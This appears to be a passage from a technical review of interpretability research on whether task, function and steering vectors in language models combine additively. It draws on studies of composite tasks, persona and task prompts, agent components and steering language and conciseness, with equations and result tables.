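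The pairs also come from different models and methods, so their results aren't directly comparable. A fairer test would extract French, German and capitals vectors from one model and add each pair at the same layer and lengths. If the rule is right, French plus capitals should produce "CHAT" more often as the vectors get stronger, while French plus German should still give one language or the other.

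## How models compute composite tasks on their own

The rule based on output aspects doesn't explain why some of the pairs that should combine work much better than others. Part of the reason may be how models solve composite tasks without added vectors. If a model normally applies one task and then the other, adding the two task vectors could start a process the model already uses. But if it normally goes straight from the input to the final answer, the vectors would have to start a different one.

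### Step by step or straight to the answer

Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for the intermediate results in their 18 chains, such as "authentic" in the chain from "bogus" to "authentic" to the Spanish "auténtico". They used the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to the residual stream at earlier layers to rank tokens at each one. Each example's score was 1 divided by the intermediate result's best rank at any layer, so a best rank of second scored 1/2. If a chain could also start with the second task, they looked for the intermediate result from that order too.

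The main analysis uses Llama 3 3B and covers only examples where the model got both the whole chain and each separate step right. This left 12 tasks with enough examples. About 82% of the examples scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5, so the intermediate result was usually either barely detectable or easy to detect.

For Spanish antonyms, nearly every example showed the intermediate result. For the chain from a film to its director to the director's year of birth, almost none did, and the model gave the right year with no sign of the director's name. When the task was to add 100 to a number and then double it, some examples showed the intermediate result and others didn't. Accuracy was only weakly related to how visible the intermediate result was ($r^2 = 0.22$ across tasks), so neither route was clearly better.

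Khandelwal and Pavlick found a much better predictor in how well a fixed offset could turn the input's embedding into the answer's output vector. They fitted one offset per task on 100 examples and tested it on the rest. The better the offset fitted, the less often the intermediate result was visible ($r^2 = 0.65$, and about the same on average in other Llama 3 and OLMo models). This makes sense for antonyms, which no fixed offset can produce.

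This correlation calls for caution because it rests on about a dozen tasks and fell to 0.30 when Khandelwal and Pavlick decoded the intermediate results with a different method. They also measured the fit by cosine similarity, which could be high just because a task's answers resemble one another. For example, an offset that points towards years in general might score well on birth years without identifying the right year.

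The logit lens can also miss information that isn't in a form the output layer can read. To test whether the intermediate results it does show affect the model's prediction, Khandelwal and Pavlick took a state from the middle of a German antonym prompt and put it into a Spanish antonym prompt for a different word. If the state contains the first word's antonym, the model should tend to translate that antonym into Spanish. In the examples where the logit lens showed an intermediate result, the prediction shifted this way and the original answer lost most of its support. The German answer also gained support. Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that the transplanted state contained either the German answer itself or a function vector for translation into German. If it was a function vector, the model's own state held both the result of the first task and an instruction for the second.

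### Changing one part of the computation

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a similar chain in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a closed commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They worked at Anthropic, so they had access to the model's internals.

Their method replaces the model's multilayer perceptrons with a network of 30 million features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as "Texas". The researchers trace how the features influence one another and the output to form a hypothesis about how the model reached its answer, then test it by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

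The model completed one prompt, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", with "Austin". The traced features led from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas and "capital" to Austin. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model give words that weren't capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California features made the model answer "Sacramento".

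The model also used a shortcut alongside the two steps. A model can therefore use both routes to reach the same answer, so seeing an intermediate result doesn't show that the whole answer was computed from it.

The same paper has a multilingual case that is closer to adding a translation vector and an antonym vector. The task combines an operation (antonym or synonym), a word ("small" or "hot") and a language. The English antonym of "small" is "large". Changing only the operation should give a synonym such as "little", changing only the word to "hot" should give "cold", and changing only the language to French should give "grand". According to a review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* on a personal blog, all three swaps worked well, though an intervention could need about four times the normal activation. The review also reports that features specific to one language were mostly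 near the input and output, while the middle layers had more features shared across languages.

Other models may handle language in a similar way. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports changing a model's output language through a small set of language features in the final layers. If a model computes the operation and the language separately, a vector for each could in principle change one without affecting the other.

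However, a successful swap is only limited evidence that adding task vectors will work. A swap suppresses the old feature before activating the new one, whereas adding a vector leaves existing features in place. During a swap, the prompt also supplies the rest of the task, but two task vectors added to a bare word have to supply both the operation and the language at a single position.

Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their cases as proof that a mechanism exists, without claiming that it is typical. The method also treats the model's attention patterns as fixed, so the features can show what happens to information after an attention head has moved it, but not why the head attended to one word rather than another. This is a significant gap for studying function vectors, which come from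 the outputs of attention heads.

### What the two routes mean for a sum

If a researcher adds an antonym vector and a Spanish vector while the model processes "bogus", the residual stream can carry the Spanish vector forward while the next layers find the antonym, "authentic". Later layers could then translate that word into Spanish. This would be the same process the model already uses for Spanish antonyms.

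This is consistent with the partial success of the French antonym sums in Llama 3 8B. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that antonym–translation chains tend to go through an intermediate result in the smaller Llama 3 3B. But nobody has examined the model's internal computation during the sum, so the resemblance could be a coincidence.

Adding vectors looks less promising for the film example. A film-to-director vector should make the model name the director, but the model usually finds the director's birth year without any visible trace of that name. The person-to-birth-year vector comes from examples that start with a person, so adding it to a film title might produce the film's release year. A single vector for film to director's birth year could trigger the direct route instead.

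This suggests that plain sums should come closest to direct vectors on tasks that the model solves step by step, but none of the studies covered here tests this.

Khandelwal and Pavlick's results only partly support the idea that the direct route is itself a sum. In such a sum, a fixed offset $d_f$ would perform the first task and another offset $d_g$ the second, so $x + d_f + d_g$ would give the final answer with no separate intermediate step. Fixed offsets should then fit both steps of a direct task well, but the results showed this only for the second step. How well an offset fitted the second step was related to the route ($r^2 = 0.51$), but the fit for the first step had almost no relation to it ($r^2 = 0.02$).

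A model can also fail at a chain even when it can do both steps, whichever route it uses. On four of the chains, the share of such failures fell from 72% in the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 to 39% in the 405-billion version, with no improvement between 70 and 405 billion. OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model that can write out its reasoning before answering, failed on 18%, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. Writing out the first result lets the model use it as the input to the second step, which isn't possible when a task vector is added before a one-word answer.

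### Examples of one task do add up

Models do add task information in at least one case, when a prompt contains several examples of the same task and the model has to combine what each one shows. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) studies how this combination produces a function vector, mainly in Gemma 2 2B but also in larger Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models.

They first extracted a function vector from a complete prompt with three, five or ten examples. Then they extracted a vector for each example separately, by restricting attention so that the last token could read only that example and the query word. If $v_i$ is the vector from example $i$, the question is whether the full vector is close to a weighted sum:

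$$v \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i v_i$$

The researchers fitted one set of weights to a whole batch of prompts, so they couldn't tune the weights to each prompt. The weighted sum still had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the full vector and explained at least 87.5% of its variance. It worked almost as well as the full vector when they added it to prompts without examples. Wang and colleagues report in slides for the conference talk that it recovered at least 97% of the full vector's accuracy.

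High similarity is less surprising here than it would be for two different tasks. Suppose each example's vector is the task's vector plus an error that is specific to the example:

$$v_i = v_{\text{task}} + e_i$$

If the weights add up to one, the weighted sum is

$$v_{\text{task}} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i e_i$$

Averaging vectors from several examples of one task keeps the task at full strength while the errors partly cancel, so more examples give a better estimate of the task. A researcher combining a vector for French with one for capitals wants to keep the differences between them, and averaging would weaken both vectors. Adding them at full strength avoids this, but the sum is no longer an estimate of any task that the examples demonstrated.

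Wang and colleagues also show that the weights depend on the other examples in the prompt. They built prompts in which two thirds of the examples were ambiguous. "Put → put" could mean changing a verb to the past tense or copying it, whereas "buy → bought" fits only the past tense. In prompts with ten examples, the clear ones received 61% of the function-vector heads' attention to examples. That fell to 32% when the researchers blocked information from passing between examples. The model therefore reduces the influence of ambiguous examples, rather than treating "put → put" as a request to copy and change tense together.

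Adding two finished vectors skips this adjustment. The heads cannot compare the examples behind the French vector with those behind the capitals vector, and the strengths remain as the researcher set them.

Wang and colleagues suggest their result may help explain why prompts that mix tasks produce mixed answers. They found no sign that one example's contribution suppresses the others while the vector forms, but stress that tasks could still compete in later layers. They tested only simple mappings from one word to another, so it is an open question whether composite tasks behave the same way.

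### Combinations as uncertainty about the task

Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, give combinations of task vectors a more precise meaning. They trained small transformers from scratch on sequences that each came from one hidden task. In the simplest case, a task is a biased die, and the model sees a series of rolls without being told which of three dice produced them. The model's state was approximately

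$$h \approx \mu + \nu + \sum_k \beta_k \theta_k, \qquad \beta_k \ge 0, \qquad \sum_k \beta_k = 1$$

Here $\mu$ is the average state, $\nu$ depends on the latest token, and $\theta_k$ is the vector for task $k$, measured as a difference from the average. The weights $\beta_k$ closely followed the Bayesian probability that task $k$ had produced the sequence. As the number of rolls grew, the weight on the correct die approached one.

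To test whether the weights affect the model's predictions, Yan and colleagues replaced them with random ones. The predictions moved towards the mixture of the three dice given by the new weights. Their KL divergence from that mixture, which would be zero if the two distributions were identical, was 0.03, compared with 0.11 without the intervention.

Weights of one half each therefore mean that the model has equal evidence for two tasks, and its best prediction is a mixture of their separate answers. This agrees with what Xiong and colleagues found when they inserted averages of two task vectors into Llama 3 8B. A plain sum has weights of 1 and 1, which can't be probabilities because they add up to 2. With three equally common tasks, the geometry is even less favourable. The vectors are differences from the average, so $\theta_1 + \theta_2 + \theta_3 = 0$, and therefore

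$$\theta_1 + \theta_2 = -\theta_3$$

Adding the first two task vectors is then the same as subtracting the third. In a model with many more tasks, the sum doesn't have to point away from any one task's vector, but the theory doesn't imply that adding the sum will make the model do both tasks. If the model had learned a composite task in training, that task would have its own vector, which the theory doesn't require to equal the sum of the two component vectors.

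The evidence from full-sized language models is more limited. Yan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct up to 128 statements by one of three personas, and the weight on the correct persona rose from one third to 0.95. They measured the model's internal states without changing them, so the result doesn't show that these persona weights control what the model writes.

Even in the small models, the description fits the middle layers best and fails in some places. In one experiment, the tasks were random rules for choosing the next symbol from the current one. By the last layer, about half of the variation due to task and symbol came from their interaction. A task's contribution to the state then depended heavily on the latest symbol, so one fixed vector per task no longer summarized it well. The description also failed when the model had to complete a hidden string of brackets, because the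 correct next bracket depends on the whole earlier string. Some tasks therefore can't be reduced to a constant vector and have no suitable vector to add.

Lee and Vijayan (2026), in *Functional Subspace, Where Language Models Can Use Vector Algebra to Solve Problems*, combine the states of words instead of tasks. They tested whether the state at an answer word, $a$, is a linear function of the state at the query word, $q$, and at the separator between them, $s$. Along any one direction, the formula is

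$$a = \alpha q + \beta s + \gamma$$

This formula is more flexible than a fixed offset because $\alpha$ can be negative. With $a = -q + \gamma$, applying the formula twice returns the original value, so a single formula could turn "big" into "small" and back. In six models of 6 to 32 billion parameters, the three best-fitting directions had an average $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.99 on six single-word tasks. Shuffling the answers reduced this average to about 0.01.

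The good fit doesn't show that models find answers this way, because Lee and Vijayan recorded these states on examples whose answers were already in the prompt. Attention could have copied information from the query and separator to the answer's position. They also changed the state at the final separator along the best three directions. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and task, this changed the answer in at least 70% of trials, compared with at most 25% for the three worst directions. The best three directions therefore affect the answer, but the experiments include only single tasks, so they don't test whether the contributions of two tasks add.

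### What one vector can't express

Some composite tasks may be beyond any single vector, whether or not it is a sum.

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* proposes that an added task vector works like a single example, formed by blending the examples it came from. The theory behind this uses simplified transformers with linear attention, trained on linear regression. Let $\bar x$ be the blended input and $\bar y$ the blended output. For a query $q$, the simplest version of such a model gives

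$$\hat y \propto \bar y\, (\bar x \cdot q)$$

The term in brackets is a number, so every answer is a multiple of the same vector $\bar y$, which means the mapping has rank one. Such a mapping can't send $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $x$ unless the two vectors are multiples of each other, because both answers must be multiples of $\bar y$. The paper tests one-to-one mappings that no rank-one predictor can solve and reports that task vectors fail on them in practical language models too.

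Taken literally, the formula would rule out many task vectors that work. A single country–capital vector works well, even though "Paris" and "Tokyo" aren't multiples of one vector. Antonym vectors show that some swaps work too. A real model has already learned many tasks in training, and one example may be enough to identify the right one. The limit probably matters most for tasks that a single example doesn't identify.

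The same algebra shows what would happen to a plain sum. Adding the blended examples for tasks $f$ and $g$ gives

$$\hat y \propto (\bar y_f + \bar y_g)\,\big((\bar x_f + \bar x_g) \cdot q\big)$$

Every answer is now a multiple of the two blended outputs added together. Keeping the examples separate gives a different result:

$$\hat y \propto \bar y_f\,(\bar x_f \cdot q) + \bar y_g\,(\bar x_g \cdot q)$$

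Here the answer depends on which example the query resembles more. This may partly explain why injecting several vectors into a prompt with examples consistently improved on the standard method in the paper's experiments. But even the separate version only chooses between the tasks or mixes them, and doesn't apply $g$ to the result of $f$.

If an added vector acts like an example, adding two vectors should work no better than a prompt with examples of each task but none that combine them. Such prompts often weren't enough in Xu, Shi and Liang's experiments. The French antonym sums are a partial exception, but those vectors were trained directly for accuracy, so they may not behave like blended examples.

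Weighted sums of a fixed set of task vectors also can't represent every task. Three task vectors that add up to zero span only a plane, but describing an arbitrary six-sided die takes five numbers, so weighted sums of those vectors can't cover every possible die. Yan and colleagues prove more generally that if new tasks vary in many more ways than the learned task vectors can express, a model that predicts them accurately must use states outside the space those vectors span. Their small models did this after training on a wide enough range of tasks, and the states for new tasks were almost perpendicular to the vectors for the main training tasks.

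They found a similar pattern in pretrained models, using nearly composite tasks. They made these by unnaturally changing the input word or the answer in familiar word tasks, such as translating English to French. In 11 of 12 models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the states for the original tasks moved towards their task vectors as more examples appeared in the prompt. The states for the altered tasks stayed nearly perpendicular to those vectors.

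If the models had represented an altered French task as the French vector plus a vector for the change, the French part should still have been visible. Its absence is some of the most direct evidence that a model's own state for an unfamiliar combination isn't the sum of its parts. The evidence would be weaker if the models can't perform the altered tasks, because their states would then only show how they fail. Adding the vectors could also still work when a researcher does it, since a model may respond correctly to a state that it wouldn't reach by itself.

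## At which layers and positions the effects of two instructions add

A model's state for an unfamiliar combination of tasks isn't always the sum of its parts, but familiar combinations might be different. Instruction-tuned models routinely handle prompts that combine a persona with a task, such as "As Yoda, write a haiku about Monday mornings". Xu looked for the layers and positions at which the effects of persona and task add. He used the four-prompt design, which changes the persona and the task first separately and then together. He tested the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and of Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters.

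His first set of prompts pairs four personas (Warren Buffett, Karl Marx, Yoda and Maya Angelou) with three tasks (the haiku, a comment on universal basic income and a book recommendation). A second set pairs eight longer personas, such as a doctor who has practised for 25 years, with six tasks. The neutral persona is "a thoughtful person", and the neutral task is to give advice on a difficult decision.

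### The substitution test

Xu runs the model on a prompt with both the persona and the task. At one layer and one position, he replaces the residual stream with the sum $h_{BB} + D_X + D_Y$. The other positions keep their normal states, and the later layers run as usual. To measure the effect, he feeds the ten tokens that the unaltered model writes to both the altered and unaltered models, and compares the probabilities they give to each next token. Using the same text for both prevents a difference in one early token from changing the tokens after it.

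He reports the difference as a KL divergence. If $P(w)$ is the unaltered model's probability for token $w$, and $Q(w)$ is the altered model's, then

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_w P(w) \log \frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

If the unaltered model is almost certain of the next token, a KL of 0.033 (using natural logarithms) means that the altered model gives that token a probability of about 97%, and a KL of 1.371 means about 25%. Xu treats the output as essentially unchanged when the KL is below 0.1. He doesn't say whether his figures are sums or averages over the ten tokens, so they are most useful for comparing layers or positions.

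### Additivity weakens in later layers

The table gives the median KL for the 12 pairs in the first set, with the layer in brackets.

| Model | Position | Early layer | Middle layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Last prompt token | 0.0004 (6) | 0.033 (10) | 0.371 (14) |
| Gemma 2 2B | First generated token | 0.002 (6) | 0.005 (10) | 0.049 (14) |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Last prompt token | 0.022 (7) | 0.026 (11) | 0.065 (15) |
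| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | First generated token | 0.027 (7) | 0.050 (11) | 0.118 (15) |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Last prompt token | 0.031 (9) | 0.030 (14) | 0.074 (20) |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | First generated token | 0.021 (9) | 0.045 (14) | 0.104 (20) |

By layer 18, the KL at Gemma's last prompt token had risen to 1.371, so at least in Gemma, the sum is a good replacement for the real state in early layers but a poor one in later layers. The KL rises much less in the Qwen models.

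Xu writes that the sum stays accurate for more layers at the first generated tokens than at the last prompt token. This is true of Gemma, but in both Qwen models the first generated token had the higher KL at the later layer. Longer personas didn't have a consistent effect. They lowered the KL at the last prompt token from 0.371 to 0.229 at layer 14 of Gemma, but raised it from 0.065 to 0.112 at layer 15 of the smaller Qwen model.

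Additivity might fade in the last layers partly because they have to produce a word. The right next word in a haiku by Yoda depends on the persona and the task together, so a state that determines this word can't represent them separately. Yan and colleagues studied small transformers that combined a task with the latest token, rather than a persona with a task. They proved that if a middle layer represents the two as a sum, two more layers can be enough to turn the sum into the correct prediction. The proof shows only that such a model is possible, but it explains how a state could be additive halfway through and not at the end.

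The KL may be very low in early layers only because the replaced state hardly matters there. The persona's words are still in the prompt, and after a replacement at layer 6, many later layers can still attend to them. To rule this out, Xu would have to insert a wrong state at the same place, such as the neutral state without the persona's effect. If that also gave a KL near 0.0004, the low KL for the sum would be little evidence that the effects add. He reports KL only for the correct sum, so his figures show that the sum does little harm as a replacement in early layers, but not that the model gets the persona or the task from it.

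### Why a large interaction term can be harmless

At the first generated token in layer 14 of Gemma, the sum of the separate effects had a median cosine similarity of 0.935 with the joint effect. This sounds almost identical, but two vectors at that angle differ by at least

$$\sqrt{1 - 0.935^2} \approx 0.35$$

times the length of the joint effect, however long the sum is. For a typical pair of persona and task, the interaction term is therefore at least a third as long as the joint effect. Yet the median KL at the same layer and position was only 0.049.

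Xu suggests that normalization may explain this. Before a layer uses the residual stream, it divides the state by its root mean square:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \frac{h}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i h_i^2}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries, and the formula leaves out a learned rescaling of each entry. If the real state and its replacement differed only in length, this step would make them identical. Xu offers this as a possible explanation but didn't test it. It can't be the full explanation if the two states also differ in direction.

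A large interaction term is weak evidence that adding two vectors will fail. Xu compares the interaction term with the joint effect, but the model processes the whole state, which also includes everything the four prompts have in common. If the joint effect were a tenth as long as the state, an interaction term half as long as the joint effect would change the state by only 5% of its length. The interaction could also lie mostly in directions that later layers barely use.

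### A sum can't replace the persona's words

Removing the persona from the prompt is a harder test, because task vectors have to work without the instruction there. Xu gave Gemma "As a thoughtful person" followed by the task, inserted a state at the last prompt token, and compared the output with Gemma's output when the prompt contains the long persona. The medians are over 24 pairs.

| Inserted state | KL from the output with the persona |
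|---|---|
| None | 3.05 |
| Sum, at layer 14 | 2.84 |
| True joint state, at layer 14 | 2.64 |
| Sum, at layers 10, 12 and 14 | 2.81 |
| Sum, at nine layers from 6 to 22 | 3.01 |

The sum reduced the KL by only 7%, but even the true state, taken directly from the prompt with both instructions, reduced it by only 13%. Most of the failure therefore comes from trying to put a persona into a single position. Addition may also have lost something, since the sum achieved only about half of the true state's reduction.

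Inserting the sum at more layers didn't help. Xu suggests that fixing the state at many layers stops the model from passing information forward normally. He thinks the sum failed overall because a model normally attends to the persona's words again as it generates each token, and one inserted state can't reproduce that.

He also checked longer outputs for words that fit the persona, such as "scalability" for an engineer and "diagnosis" for a doctor. He chose the words before running the experiment. For each of 24 pairs, he again changed the state at the last prompt token in layer 14, and Gemma then generated 80 tokens. He counted the outputs that contained at least one of the chosen words.

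| Prompt and change | Outputs with a persona word |
|---|---|
| Persona and task, no change | 16 of 24 (66.7%) |
| Persona and task, sum inserted | 14 of 24 (58.3%) |
| Persona and task, persona effect subtracted | 15 of 24 (62.5%) |
| Task only, no change | 1 of 24 (4.2%) |

In Xu's test, subtracting the persona's effect preserved slightly more of what the persona contributes to the output than adding it did, so the test can't distinguish a state that contains the persona from one that doesn't. Xu nevertheless concludes that the sum preserves this contribution. The only large difference is between prompts with and without the persona's words.

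### Which tokens carry a task, and for how long

Task vectors work better for single-word tasks, because the model needs the task only once, but the position still matters. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* used a method like Hendel and colleagues' to extract task vectors from several tokens of prompts with examples, in Gemma 3 models of 4 to 27 billion parameters. Vectors from the colon just before the answer worked on prompts without examples, but vectors from most of the other formatting tokens, such as the "Q" before each question, didn't. A simple classifier could still reliably identify the prompt's task from those other tokens' states.

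A test that only checks whether both tasks can be detected in a state could pass even where adding a task vector would have no effect. The main findings also held in Qwen3 models of 4 to 14 billion parameters.

For some tasks, a vector at a single position wasn't enough. On two counting tasks, one of which was counting the fruits in a short list, vectors from prompts with 32 examples recovered less than half of the accuracy that the examples themselves gave. The paper suggests that such tasks require the model to keep track of intermediate information.

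Vectors could guide answers longer than one token, but their effect faded when the answer consisted of independent subtasks. The paper's longer tasks include giving the opposites of three words in a row. Two vectors could add perfectly at the first token and still fail to control the rest of the answer. Adding them again at each new token might help, but Xu's experiments without the persona made changes only at the last prompt token.

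### Additivity in output probabilities

Researchers can also test additivity without looking inside the model. Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, did this for 552 language models. They changed prompts by adding "Let's think step by step", by repeating the whole prompt, or by doing both. For a fixed list of responses, they recorded how each change shifted the log-probability that a model gave to each response, and compared the shift from both changes with the sum of the separate shifts:

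$$v_{\text{both}} \approx v_{\text{think}} + v_{\text{repeat}}$$

This is the additive prediction $p_a p_b / p_0$ written in logarithms, without the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one.

The median relative error was 0.062, but it can't be compared directly with Xu's much larger interaction terms because the denominators differ. Oyama and colleagues divided the error by the length of $v_{\text{both}} + c$, where $c$ is the difference between a model's original log-probabilities and the average over all models. If $c$ were ten times as long as the shift $v_{\text{both}}$ and at right angles to it, an error of 62% of the shift would count as about 6%. The figure supports using the sum to predict where a model will end up relative to other models, but it doesn't measure how accurately the sum predicts the shift itself.

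Benchmark scores give some support for additivity that doesn't depend on this denominator. Across 485 models and five benchmarks, the sum of the two separate score changes correlated at 0.84 to 0.92 with the score change from making both modifications together. Correlation isn't a strict test either, since it would be perfect even if every joint change were half the sum. The two modifications are also mild and leave the original question in place. Oyama and colleagues note that additivity would follow if a linear approximation describes the changes well, so their result may not extend to larger or conflicting modifications.

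Fujikawa, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Behavior Maps*, applied a similar method to agents, which are language models running in software that lets them take a series of actions. They added components to this software. "Retrieve" brings back relevant older steps, and "summarise" condenses them. Before every action, "replan" rewrites the plan and "think" makes the model reason in writing. For 12 models, they measured how each component changed the log-probabilities of the actions in 359 recorded runs of τ-bench, a benchmark that includes airline tasks. They then summed each pair's changes to predict the effect of using both components together.

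| Components | Cosine | Actual length ÷ predicted length | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieve + replan | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.25 |
| Retrieve + think | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Summarise + replan | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| Summarise + think | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| Replan + think | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| All pairs | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.46 |

These errors are relative to the actual change alone, so they are stricter than Oyama and colleagues' figure. They also show how much a good cosine can hide. If $c$ is the cosine and $r$ is the actual length divided by the predicted length,

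$$\text{error}^2 = 1 + \frac{1}{r^2} - \frac{2c}{r}$$

Even with a length ratio of 1, a cosine of 0.90 leaves an error of 0.45. Predicting that the components have no effect would give an error of 1.

Replanning and thinking were the hardest pair to predict, and their joint effect was about a quarter shorter than the sum of their separate effects. Both make the model write text before it acts, and both made the recorded actions less likely on average, whereas retrieving and summarising made them more likely. One possible explanation, which Fujikawa and colleagues don't test, is that after writing a plan the model has less left to work out when it thinks, so the two effects partly overlap.

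The results also depended on the kind of task. In six of the models, the median cosine for pairs fell to 0.81 on SWE-Bench, a set of software problems, and to 0.63 on ALFWorld, a text-based household environment. The relative error on ALFWorld was 0.97, so the sum was barely better than predicting no change. With three components, the error rose to 1.25.

All these figures describe the probabilities of actions in recorded runs, not how the combined agents behave when run. An agent that chooses a different first action soon reaches situations that the recordings don't contain, so approximate additivity here doesn't mean that success rates add. It also doesn't mean that two activation vectors would add, because a change to a prompt or an agent's software supplies text at many positions.

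### Measuring both effects in the same context

The studies of personas, prompts and agents all measure both effects from the same starting point. But researchers usually take task vectors from separate prompts and add them to a third. *Intuition Vectors from Pretrained Representations Steer Diffusion-Based Reasoning* (Haim and McNamee, 2026) shows how much this difference could matter. Its experiment gave grids of coloured cells, like those in the ARC puzzles, to DINOv3, a model that turns an image into a vector and involves no language.

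In a grid with five other cells, one cell was moved, recoloured, or both. At layer 17, the separate vectors for the move and the colour change, measured in that same grid, added up almost exactly to the vector for doing both, with a cosine of 0.998 and a relative error of about 0.05. With vectors measured on an otherwise empty grid, the cosine fell to 0.646 and the error rose to 1.17. The operations combined well, but the vector for each one depended on what else was in the grid.

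Language models may have a similar problem. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* reports that models represent a task differently when it stands alone than when it is part of a larger context. A French vector extracted from ordinary translation examples may therefore differ from the one that combines best with a capital-letters vector. Extracting both vectors with the same words and prompt format should reduce the mismatch, although evidence from an image model can only suggest this.

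The effects of adding new cells summed much less well, even from the same starting grid. Haim and McNamee started with one cell, measured the effect of adding each of five more separately, and compared the sum with the effect of adding all five together. The cosine was 0.905, but the relative error was 2.25, which implies that the sum was roughly three times as long as the actual effect. This is probably because the five changes share a component for having more cells in the grid, which the sum counts five times.

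The high cosine is also weak evidence that the sum describes the right grid. When the researchers used the wrong locations for the added cells, the cosine fell only from 0.905 to 0.887. The vectors did encode the locations, since a simple classifier could identify with 97.8% accuracy where a cell had been added, but the locations contributed little to the overall direction. Rescaling the sum to its best length would reduce the error to about 0.43 for the right locations and 0.46 for the wrong ones. A sum of task vectors could likewise have the right length and nearly the right direction without specifying the right tasks.

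## Adding attributes of a whole response: language, length and tone

Xu mostly failed to insert a persona at a single position in the prompt. Researchers who steer language, length or tone usually add a steering vector at every token the model generates, so that the attribute lasts for the whole response.

### Vectors from contrasting prompts

To extract a steering vector, researchers run the model on two sets of texts that differ in one attribute, and subtract one average activation from the other. For conciseness, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, used 540 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair were identical, except that one ended with a request such as "Be concise". At each layer, the researchers averaged the residual stream at the last token of the prompt and took the difference:

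$$v = \mu_{\text{concise}} - \mu_{\text{ordinary}}$$

For language, they contrasted 260 English texts with 260 texts in each of nine other languages. They then scaled every vector to length one, giving $\hat v$, and multiplied it by a strength $\alpha$ before adding it.

Subtracting one set's average from the other's removes whatever the two sets have in common, including the large offset that causes problems when researchers add plain averages. A sum of two steering vectors therefore doesn't need a third vector to correct for the offset.

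Language vectors still share a component, because each one is computed by subtracting the same English average. If the average activations for German, French and English were equally long and at right angles to each other, this subtraction alone would give the German and French vectors a cosine similarity of 0.5. In early layers, Kang and colleagues found similarities of roughly 0.6 to 1.0 between languages. Much of a German vector from these layers may therefore indicate only that the response is not in English.

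*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* averages activations over all the tokens in the model's responses instead of using activations from prompts. The model answers the same questions twice, once with instructions to show a trait and once with instructions to avoid it, and a second model checks that the answers comply. The resulting vectors describe the model's state while it writes in a style, whereas Kang and colleagues' vectors describe its state just before it starts.

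### What angles and lengths do to a sum

If $k$ vectors have length one and are all at right angles to each other, their sum and their average have lengths

$$\left\|\sum_{i=1}^k \hat v_i\right\| = \sqrt{k}, \qquad \left\|\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^k \hat v_i\right\| = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

The length of the summed vector determines how far the model's state moves. If the model responds to each direction separately, the sum's component along an attribute's vector determines how strongly the sum pushes the model towards that attribute.

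| Number of vectors | Length of sum | Length of average | Push per attribute, average | Push per attribute, sum rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 1.73 | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Adding the vectors keeps each one at full strength, but the sum of four vectors moves the state twice as far as one vector would, which can make the output incoherent. Averaging them avoids this but weakens every attribute. Rescaling the sum to length one is a compromise between the two.

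Real steering vectors aren't always at right angles. If two vectors of length one have a cosine similarity of $c$, their sum pushes towards each attribute with strength $1 + c$. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) measured these similarities at layer 14 of Llama 3.2 3B. The vectors for a concise and an expert tone had a similarity of −0.45, so adding them would weaken the push towards each tone by almost half. For a casual and an empathetic tone, the similarity was 0.46, which would strengthen each push by almost half.

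Unequal lengths cause a different problem, because the sum points mostly in the direction of the longer vector. At layer 7 of the same model, the longest of several personality-trait vectors was 2.8 times as long as the shortest. If those two are at right angles, their sum has a cosine similarity of 0.94 with the longer vector and 0.34 with the shorter one. The ratio was smaller at layers 14 and 21 (1.4 and 1.6). The trait with the longest vector also varied with depth.

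### Short answers in another language

Kang and colleagues tested language and conciseness vectors together in four instruction-tuned models: Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 with 14 and 32 billion. First they tried each vector alone at four layers and five strengths. Language generally worked best at the earliest of the four layers and conciseness at the next one, so they injected the vectors at those layers.

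| Model | Layer for language | Layer for conciseness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 10 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 12 | 28 |

(Conciseness did slightly better at layer 44 in the larger Qwen model, but the researchers kept the relative positions the same across models.)

The models then answered 70 English questions. The researchers measured the share of answers in the target language ($L$), the average reduction in length ($C$) and the relevance and coherence of the answers as judged by another model ($R$). They combined these into a harmonic mean, which is low if any of the three is low:

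$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{L} + \frac{1}{C} + \frac{1}{R}}$$

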